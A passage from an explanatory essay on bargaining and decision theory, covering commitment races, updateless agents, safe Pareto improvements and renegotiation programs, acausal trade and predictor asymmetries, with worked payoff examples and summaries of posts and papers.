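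This agent does better by not letting its choice depend on the coin, and Soto finds the same pattern in Chicken. If A learns what B has done and responds as well as she can, she avoids every clash. But if B knows she will do this, he will be firm, and she gets 0.2. If she is firm whatever he does, she keeps her bargaining position but can no longer avoid a clash if he is firm too. This trade-off between learning and bargaining position applies to reasoning as well as observation. She may work out that B is firm by thinking hard about him, and he may predict that she will then yield.

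Eliezer Yudkowsky objected in a comment on the post that updateless agents have no reason to avoid information, because they react to it as their past selves would have wanted. Soto agreed that such an agent can learn whatever it likes, but his concern is whether it should let its actions depend on what it learns. It has to decide this using the beliefs it starts with. Agents with different starting beliefs, or different ideas of fairness, may decide differently and clash.

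Soto has the stronger argument on the narrower question. Two updateless agents who each start with q = 0.4 can both adopt the firm policy, then learn everything about each other and still carry it out. Yudkowsky's account removes the agents' reason to stay ignorant, but it doesn't make their policies compatible. Kokotajlo likewise describes going updateless as making many commitments at once. He once resolved to be updateless and is now glad he couldn't bind himself to it.

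Another commenter proposed that agents should update on the results of their own calculations but not on what they observe, so that nobody would be penalised for thinking clearly. Soto doubted that the line between calculation and observation is sharp. He also pointed out that an agent can safely follow this rule only if it is confident that others do too.

The disagreement matters most for superintelligences, AI systems far more capable than people. Yudkowsky expects them to find a way to coordinate, as they would solve other problems that look impossible to us. Soto replies that some tasks get harder as the agent gets smarter. An AI that improves at the board game Go will beat a given person more easily, but a copy of itself will have improved just as much. More capable bargainers may also find better ways to claim a larger share. He thinks it less likely than not that most superintelligences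 will coordinate easily. Both sides have only informal arguments, and the answer depends on what such agents would initially believe about each other.

### Focal terms and fair ranges

The simplest remedy is for both parties to choose the terms that stand out, which game theorists call *focal*. In the running example, an equal exchange stands out, and two parties who each expect the other to notice it may not need to discuss it. This assumes that both describe the exchange the same way. If A's help is worth more than B's, equal contributions and equal gains both look natural, and each party may sincerely find the rule that favours it more obvious.

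A party can reduce this risk by accepting a range of terms. If A will accept anything that gives her at least 1 and B anything that gives him at least 1.25, all three rules in the table are acceptable to both, and they only need a way to choose one, such as a coin toss. However, B may learn the minimum A will accept and then insist on terms that give her no more.

An agent can discourage the other from insisting on unfair terms by accepting them only some of the time. Suppose A insists on giving only 60% and B considers an equal exchange fair. If B is committed to accepting her terms with probability 0.7, A expects 0.98 points by insisting, slightly less than the one point she would get from an equal exchange. B expects 0.14 points, whereas he would get nothing by always refusing. If A insists on giving 80%, B can accept up to 83% of the time before insisting benefits her. In general, his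 acceptance probability must stay below the payoff he thinks fair for her divided by the payoff she demands.

Parties with slightly different ideas of fairness then lose only a little. But A must be able to read this policy before she fixes her demand, because it can't deter someone who has already committed without reading it. B must also be unable to abandon the policy when he sees that 0.2 points is better than nothing.

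*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence) also scaled back its claims in April 2025. The post had claimed that each side could resist the other's influence just by not simulating the other side until after committing. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in this argument. The post then claimed only that its proposed method could stop slightly incompatible demands from escalating into disaster.

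### Commitments that leave room for revision

A party could also commit to a demand but withdraw it on discovering that it clashes with the other party's. The Center on Long-Term Risk explains that this may fail because, if A is known to withdraw whenever B has made an incompatible demand, he can exploit her by making one. In the table for Chicken, a firm demand that A would withdraw gets her no more than being flexible would, if B understands that she would withdraw it. A waiting period before commitments become binding has the same problem. If one party is known to back down at the end of the period, the other can keep its demand until then, and the first will have to back down.

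*Open-minded updatelessness* (2023) proposes a narrower kind of revision. An agent with limited time and computing power may have committed without considering some possibility at all, as opposed to considering it and thinking it unlikely. When an open-minded agent later notices the possibility, it works out what its original beliefs should have been and which plan it would have chosen with those beliefs. Suppose A bound herself to be firm because she had thought only of opponents who might yield, and it later occurs to her that some opponents may have committed without looking. If her corrected starting estimate of q is below one third, she switches to being flexible.

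She would not switch just because she sees that this opponent is firm, so she gives him less reason to be firm. However, an opponent could try to exploit her by bringing new possibilities to her attention, and it may be hard to tell a genuine oversight from one claimed for convenience. Soto thinks the approach helps identify which partial commitments are reasonably safe but does not remove the trade-off between learning and bargaining position.

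### Making a clash less harmful

The remedies described so far are meant to make the parties' demands compatible. *Safe Pareto improvements* leave the demands as they are and change what happens if those demands clash. A Pareto improvement makes at least one party better off and none worse off. It is safe if no party can end up worse off, whatever strategies they would otherwise have used.

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2022) introduced the idea in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*. In their setting, people send representatives to play a game and have no probabilities for how the representatives will play. For example, two countries that would otherwise fight over territory might instruct their representatives to accept a lottery that gives each country the same chance of winning the territory as it had of winning the war. Each country would then be as likely to get the territory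 as before, but would avoid the fighting.

The countries need to agree about their chances in a war, but they don't need to agree on a fair division. The Center on Long-Term Risk considers this a major advantage over fairness rules. It also notes that if each side keeps making the same demands, clashes become no more frequent and neither side becomes easier to exploit.

A second example is a *surrogate goal*, an extra goal that an agent adopts so that others will threaten it instead of what the agent originally cared about. If the agent gives in to threats against the surrogate exactly as readily as to threats against its original goals, a threatener loses nothing by switching to the surrogate. Any threat it then carries out does less harm.

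Two problems remain. There may be many safe improvements to choose from, which could restart the argument over terms, and each party must want to take part. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025) study both problems in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*. In their setting, the parties submit programs that can read each other's code, and each party chooses its program using its own, possibly mistaken, beliefs about the other side.

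### How a renegotiation program works

The main example is a scheduling game. Two people each have an AI assistant that must pick one of three times for a meeting, and they meet only if both assistants pick the same time.

| Time | First person gets | Second person gets |
|---|---|---|
| Slot 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Slot 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Slot 3 | 1 | 1 |
| No agreement | 0 | 0 |

Each person might think the other has probably submitted a program that picks its owner's favourite slot but gives way to any program committed to the other slot. The best reply is a program that always picks one's own favourite slot. If both reason this way, one program picks slot 1, the other picks slot 2, and the two people don't meet.

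A *renegotiation program* adds a second stage to the program a party would otherwise have submitted, which DiGiovanni and colleagues call the default. The simple version works as follows.

1. It reads the other program. If that is not a renegotiation program, it plays its default.
2. If it is, the program works out what the two defaults would do against each other.
3. It looks up its own proposed replacement for that outcome. A replacement must be at least as good for both parties as the outcome it replaces.
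4. If the other program proposes the same replacement, it plays its part in it. Otherwise it does what its default would have done against the other default.

If both programs replace a failed meeting with slot 3, each person gets one point instead of nothing. Both still have a chance at their favourite slot, because the defaults bargain exactly as before and the replacement applies only when they fail. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that each party will be willing to turn its default into such a program if it is certain that nobody will punish it for doing so.

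But one program might propose slot 1 as the replacement while the other proposes slot 2, and they would again fail to agree. The fuller version therefore works with sets of outcomes.

1. As before, each program checks that the other can renegotiate and works out the default outcome.
2. Each announces a set of outcomes that it would accept instead, all at least as good for both parties as the default. The set may depend on how the other program chooses its own.
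3. If the two sets overlap, a shared rule selects an outcome from the overlap that can't be improved for one party there without harming the other.
4. If they don't overlap, the programs play the default outcome.

The parties must still settle on one shared rule, but this does not restart their argument over terms. Neither has a reason to prefer a particular rule, since either could adopt the other's and adjust its own set to reach the same result.

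### What renegotiation guarantees

DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that parties can secure a minimum in this way. Each party's minimum is its payoff from the efficient outcome it likes least. An outcome is efficient if it can't be improved for one party without harming the other. In the scheduling game, the efficient outcomes range from slot 1 to slot 2, so each person's minimum is one point.

In the proof, each party adds fallback outcomes to their set. If the first person's program would otherwise fail to reach agreement, she adds outcomes that give her at least her minimum and give the second person exactly his. If he accepts one of these, both do at least as well as before, and otherwise nothing changes. When both parties extend their sets this way, the sets are certain to overlap.

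For this to work, her set must depend on the other player's program. Suppose that, against some program, she would have got 2 points and he 0.8. If she offered one point each whatever the program, the shared rule might select that outcome and leave her worse off. She therefore bases the fallback on what she would have got against that particular program.

The theorem says that if the parties' chosen programs would leave someone below the minimum, each can replace its program with the extended version, expect to do at least as well by its own beliefs, and be sure of the minimum once both have done so. It depends on several conditions:

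- The parties know each other's payoffs, read each other's code exactly and can recognise a renegotiation program. Every program finishes running.
- Intermediate outcomes are available, for example through lotteries.
- Adding outcomes that both parties like at least as much never leads the shared rule to a result that is worse for either.
- A party that expects to lose nothing by accepting more outcomes does accept them.
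- Each party is certain that the other will not punish it for being able to renegotiate, or for adding the fallback outcomes.

Even when all the conditions hold, the guarantee may be weak. In the running example, one efficient outcome has A giving everything and receiving nothing, so her minimum is −1. She already gets zero from a clash, so the guarantee adds nothing. It would be useful if a clash were more destructive. For example, if a clash left each party at −3, the guarantee would limit the loss to −1. DiGiovanni and colleagues also prove that the guarantee can't be strengthened in general. For some beliefs that meet the conditions, the parties end up barely above the minimum even if they renegotiate many times.

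The condition about punishment is the most questionable. When A offers a fallback, B has less to lose by holding out, so B may accept fewer outcomes or demand more from the start. In the version of Chicken above, if a clash leaves both parties at −3, being firm is better than being flexible only when the other party is flexible with a probability above 89%. If a fallback raises the result of a clash to −1, that threshold falls to 75%. In the equilibrium where both parties randomise, the fallback raises the share of encounters that end in a clash from about 1% to 6% and lowers the average payoff from 0.91 to 0.80. An improvement that is safe for any fixed pair of strategies can therefore harm both parties if they choose their strategies in anticipation of it.

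The Center on Long-Term Risk expects parties to take part only if doing so doesn't encourage the other party to demand more. It has not settled how to define that condition. One version requires that a party's demands not depend on whether the other party actually takes part, and a stricter version requires that they not depend on whether it expects the other party to take part.

A surrogate goal arguably works only if an agent adopts it before making any other bargaining commitments, since an agent that has already fixed its demands may have chosen them knowing that threats would no longer hurt it. An agent that rushes to commit to a demand may therefore lose its best chance of making a clash less harmful.

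## Committing when nobody can observe it

*Acausal trade* is cooperation between agents who cannot communicate with, affect or observe each other, perhaps because they live too far apart for light to travel between them. Suppose one civilisation wants more forests and another wants more coral reefs, and neither cares where in the universe they are. Each can turn its spare resources into one unit of what it wants or two units of what the other wants. Each gets two units if both work for the other, but only one if both work for themselves. As in the running example, working for the other means giving up one unit to provide two.

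Acausal traders rely on predicting each other rather than on being similar, as evidential cooperation in large worlds requires, so they can be very different from each other. A trader may not even know whether the other exists. Suppose a partner's help would be worth 2 points to her, and she thinks there is a 60% chance that a suitable partner exists and an 80% chance that such a partner would cooperate. She then expects 0.96 points of help, which is less than the 1 point she would give up by cooperating, even if the help depended entirely on her doing so.

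### What an unseen commitment can change

If she commits where nobody can see, the other party will behave differently only if it predicts that she has committed. The reading accuracy v is then the accuracy of a guess instead of an inspection, but the earlier condition still applies. Let h be the probability that the other party credits her with a commitment she has made, and f the probability that it credits her with one she has not made. If everyone else is committed and committing takes no effort, she gains by committing when h > 2f.

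A commitment may be easier to predict than a choice. A guest who never eats meat is much easier to plan a meal for than one who weighs up the farm, the supplier and the company each time, even if both care equally about animals. Similarly, even if a distant party cannot follow a day of deliberation about how to treat an alien, it may still work out that agents who think about such cases tend to adopt a matching policy, because the policy is simple and benefits everyone who shares it.

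However, as with predictions of choices, the prediction must depend on whatever leads her to adopt the policy, not just be usually right. Suppose the other party reconstructs her reasoning and always predicts adoption when she adopts the policy. Then f is the probability that it would still predict adoption if she rejected the policy. If she rejected it because she found a flaw in the argument, the other party might find the same flaw, but it would have no way of knowing if she rejected it on a whim. She should adopt the policy only if f is below one half, meaning that whatever led her to reject it would more likely than not have changed the prediction too.

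### Whether the prediction problem has only moved

One objection is that the other party must now predict whether she has committed instead of whether she will cooperate, and she may have spent just as long deciding whether to commit.

A comment under *Towards a New Decision Theory* describes a case where this objection succeeds. Two people each design an AI system, and the systems play a single prisoner's dilemma without seeing each other's source code. Each designer receives her own system's score. The commenter reasons that if the designers would defect in this game themselves, they should also program their systems to defect, even if this means adding an exception to an otherwise updateless program. Choosing a hidden program amounts to choosing a move, so the designers are in a prisoner's dilemma themselves.

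Moving the question back helps only if the earlier question is easier. It could be easier if a powerful agent was once a simple one. A party might be unable to simulate the powerful agent but able to understand its younger version, which could allow a trade in three steps:

1. The simple agent commits to reward anyone who helps it, and the other party works out that it has done so.
2. The other party helps.
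3. The simple agent grows powerful enough to check what the other party did, and returns the help.

This works as a promise to reciprocate that relies on a prediction instead of a visible contract. Its drawback is that the agent has to commit while it still knows very little, as in a commitment race.

The objection is therefore right that somebody still has to make a prediction, but predicting a policy may be easier than predicting a choice. The experiments with strangers measured how well people predict choices, so they are little help in estimating how much easier predicting a policy might be.

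### Updateless choice in full

An updateless agent behaves as if it had committed in advance, without ever performing an act of commitment. *Updateless Decision Theory*, a reference article on the theory (UDT for short), defines the optimal agent as the one with the best policy, judged by its prior beliefs. A policy here is a complete mapping from observations to actions. Writing U for utility and E for an expected value, the theory differs from evidential decision theory as follows:

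- After observing o, an evidential agent chooses the act a with the highest E[U | a, o].
- An agent using the first version of UDT also chooses a single act, but scores it by its prior beliefs, without updating on o.
- An agent using the corrected version, UDT 1.1, finds the policy π with the highest E[U | π] by its prior beliefs, and then does whatever π prescribes for o.

McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the score of a policy f as

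EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) U(E),

where each E is now a possible course of events and M(f, E) is the weight the agent gives it if it implements f. The agent can do this whole calculation before receiving any input. When an input arrives, it only has to look up the response.

The correction matters when an agent has to coordinate with versions of itself that see something different. Suppose someone tosses a coin, shows it to the agent and offers it $10 or $20. The agent gets the money only if it would have made the same choice had the coin landed the other way. Under the first version, an agent that thinks its other self will choose $20 with probability z expects 20z dollars from choosing $20 and 10(1 − z) from choosing $10, so it takes the $10 if z is below one third. Under UDT 1.1, it compares whole policies and always takes the $20.

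*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* describes an agent with one general commitment, which is to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to. The agent acts as if it had made every commitment it would have wanted, including commitments for situations it never thought about. It doesn't need a lawyer or a deposit for each bargain. But it also carries out a threat at its own expense if its prior beliefs made the threat worthwhile, for example because it expected that people would rarely defy agents who carry out their threats.

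### How this differs from a binding act

One difference is that a causal agent's choice depends on when it can commit. *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* describes a coin bet in which an agent willing to pay $100 on heads gets $1,000 on tails. Suppose the predictor makes a detailed copy of the agent before the toss. A causal agent will commit to paying before the predictor makes the copy, because its commitment affects what the copy does. Once the copy exists, the causal agent will refuse, even if it hasn't yet seen the coin. An updateless agent pays in either case.

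In acausal trade, nothing an agent does at any time affects the distant party's prediction of it. An agent that considers only the causal effects of its actions therefore has no reason to commit itself, even if doing so would be easy, unless it thinks it may be the copy that the distant party simulates to make the prediction.

Another difference is that an updateless agent can always change its mind and defect, whereas Odysseus could not leave the mast. The philosopher William MacAskill's Bomb case shows how demanding keeping a commitment can then be. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* gives a version in which a long-dead predictor has left the last person in the universe two transparent boxes. If she takes the right-hand box, she will spend hours cleaning up glitter. If she takes the left-hand box, a bomb inside will burn her to death, but the predictor put it there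 only because it expected her to choose the right-hand box. The predictor's error rate is one in a trillion trillion.

Before seeing the boxes, she would have preferred a policy of always taking the left-hand box, because it almost certainly saves her the cleaning and carries only a minute chance of burning. But now she can see the bomb, and following the policy still means taking that box. Critics regard this as decisive evidence against such theories. *On Functional Decision Theory* makes the related point that people who take one box in Newcomb's problem usually end up richer, but in the version with transparent boxes a person can always get $1,000 more by taking both.

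The other party cares less about whether the act is rational than about whether the agent will go through with it. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* treats whether anyone could follow such a principle when her life was at stake as an empirical question. Anyone relying on an updateless partner has to answer that question and also predict which policy the partner would have chosen.

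The time from which an agent judges its policies also matters. Suppose someone copies an agent exactly, and a coin toss then decides which of the two can give up one point so that the other gets two. Before the toss, a policy of helping is worth half a point on average. After the toss, the one who can help gains nothing by doing so. *FDT Does Not Endorse Itself in Asymmetric Games* (2025) argues that functional decision theory (FDT), a related theory from Yudkowsky and Soares, takes the agent's role as given, at least in its published form. An updateless agent does not, so it helps. An agent that knew in advance it would play this game would therefore want to become updateless.

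### Parfit's hitchhiker

In Parfit's hitchhiker, only one party has to predict the other. The driver must decide whether to rescue the man in the desert before finding out whether he will pay. Once the man is at a cash machine in town, a causal agent keeps the money. An evidential agent does too, because he already knows that the driver rescued him and paying would give him no further good news. An updateless agent pays, because he follows the policy that looked best before the rescue.

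Suppose the driver foresees correctly with probability p whether a man will pay, and rescues only those he expects to pay. If the man values the rescue at V and the fee is F, he expects p(V − F) if he is someone who pays and (1 − p)V if he is not. Paying is the better policy when

p > V / (2V − F).

If the rescue is worth only twice the fee, p must exceed 0.667. If it is worth $1 million and the fee is $1,000, p only needs to be slightly above one half, so the man has reason to be someone who pays even if the driver is a poor judge of character.

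But being someone who pays helps only if the driver acts on his prediction. Suppose p is 0.6, half of all stranded men pay, and the trip takes $100 worth of time and fuel. Of the men the driver expects not to pay, 40% will pay anyway, so he expects $400 from rescuing one of them. He therefore rescues everybody, and no one gains by being someone who pays. His prediction affects whom he rescues only if fewer than about one in seven men pay. If the trip took $500 worth of time and fuel, he would refuse the men he expected not to pay even when half of all stranded men pay.

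The man's reason to pay also depends on how the driver predicts what he'll do. If the driver judges by his honest face, the man already knows he has one, and deciding to pay doesn't change it. DiGiovanni's *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* argues that most supposed everyday examples of Newcomb's problem stop being examples once the agent takes account of information like this. The man would have a better reason to pay if the driver could tell whether he was updateless, though an updateful man would then try to pass for an updateless one.

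### When one party predicts much better than the other

Being the better predictor can be a disadvantage. *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma* starts from a game that Soares and Fallenstein described in 2015. A person and an updateless agent that can simulate her completely each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the number of dollars they wrote, and otherwise both get nothing. The person can't simulate the agent, but she has heard that it predicts very well. She reasons that if she writes 9, it will foresee this and write 1, so she writes 9. The agent writes 1, and she gets $9 while it gets $1.

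The variant limits the numbers to between 0 and 3. Cooperating means writing 1, and defecting means writing 2. If the weaker predictor cooperates, the stronger one defects and the weaker gets $1. If the weaker predictor defects, the stronger one cooperates, because $1 is better than nothing, and the weaker gets $2. So the weaker predictor defects. The stronger one need not predict perfectly. If it is right with probability p, the weaker expects 2p dollars from defecting and $1 from cooperating, so it defects whenever p is above one half.

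Commenters on the post pointed out that the game is not a prisoner's dilemma, despite its name. A player who knows that the other will defect does best by cooperating, which makes the game closer to Chicken. The table compares the game with the running example.

| Game and stronger predictor | Weaker predictor's move | Stronger predictor's reply | Weaker gets | Stronger gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
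| Number game, selfish | cooperate | defect | 1 | 2 |
| Number game, selfish | defect | cooperate | 2 | 1 |
| Running example, selfish | cooperate | defect | −1 | 2 |
| Running example, selfish | defect | defect | 0 | 0 |
| Running example, reciprocator | cooperate | cooperate | 1 | 1 |
| Running example, reciprocator | defect | defect | 0 | 0 |

In a true prisoner's dilemma, the weaker predictor gains nothing from a selfish opponent by committing to a move. The two parties can cooperate when only one can foresee the other's choice, but only if the stronger predictor is a reciprocator and the weaker one thinks this more likely than not. If help can be given in varying amounts, however, the weaker predictor can again gain by fixing her terms, just as a firm party gains from a flexible one.

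Commenters disagreed about whether the person in the number game had committed to anything. One argued that fixing her move was equivalent to a binding commitment in this game, because it narrows what the other player thinks she might do. Another replied that she had just made a move. The first view explains the result better, since the result would be the same if she showed her number and left the room. A third commenter noted that a rock on an accelerator pedal would beat any intelligent driver at Chicken, but that someone who tries to make herself as unresponsive as a rock faces the usual difficulties of committing.

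The weaker predictor's advantage depends on whether she is right about how the other will respond. If the stronger predictor would certainly accept an even split but might refuse to write 1 when she demands 9, she should write 9 only if she thinks the chance of refusal is below four in nine. The stronger predictor could adopt a policy of refusing, but this deters only people who know about it, and a weak predictor may not. If both write 9 regardless of what the other does, both get nothing, as in a commitment race.

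### A shared contract in place of simulation

Two powerful agents may be unable to simulate each other in detail, since each would need computing power comparable to the other's. On one view of acausal trade, they can instead rely on a *contract*, a small computation that both allow to determine some narrow part of their behaviour. They give it this influence before knowing what its output will be. The computation takes into account the range of situations in which agents might be following the contract and calculates what each agent should do.

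Two agents who run the same computation get the same result, just as anyone who adds 23 and 17 gets 40, whatever their reason for adding. In the running example, the contract might require both parties to help whenever help is worth twice what the helper gives up. Each needs to know only the few facts about the other's world that the contract uses. Laws, social norms and moral rules coordinate people in a similar way, without controlling the rest of their lives. Agents who can communicate can agree on a contract openly, while those who can't would have to find it among the simple ideas that any capable agent is likely to consider.

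This reduces how much each party has to predict, but each must still predict whether the other will follow the contract. In ordinary dealings, she can read the contract her partner proposes and test the program he sends. A distant agent gives her nothing to check and may benefit from her help without helping in return. Defenders of the view reply that she doesn't need to predict any particular agent. The contract can estimate how many agents of a certain kind would follow it, and take effect only if that number is high enough. That would protect her from a few defectors, but not from a wrong estimate.

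The parties must also choose the same contract. If three contracts are equally natural and each party picks one at random, they match one time in three, and a party that gives full help each time loses a third of a point on average. If both instead divide their help equally among the same three contracts, each gets the full point. If their lists of three have only two contracts in common, each gives a whole unit of help but receives two thirds of a unit, and gains a third of a point.

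DiGiovanni doubts that advanced AI systems would choose procedures similar enough to agree on fair demands. He distinguishes problems where everyone would agree on the outcome if they could coordinate from bargaining problems, where each party may insist on a different efficient outcome. A shared contract seems plausible for the first kind, such as an equal exchange between parties in identical positions. It is much less plausible in the forests and reefs case if one civilisation's help is worth more than the other's, because neither can find out which rule of fairness the other considers obvious.

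More than one set of expectations about each other may be stable. *Anthropic Decision Theory* describes "self-confirming linkings", beliefs about how agents' decisions are connected that are true if the agents hold them. If two parties both believe they will follow the same contract, each has a reason to follow it. If both believe their choices are unconnected, neither follows it, and neither discovers what they could have gained. An agent might correct such a belief through dealings with other agents nearby, but a civilisation that will never see the other's forests or reefs can't correct it through the trade itself.
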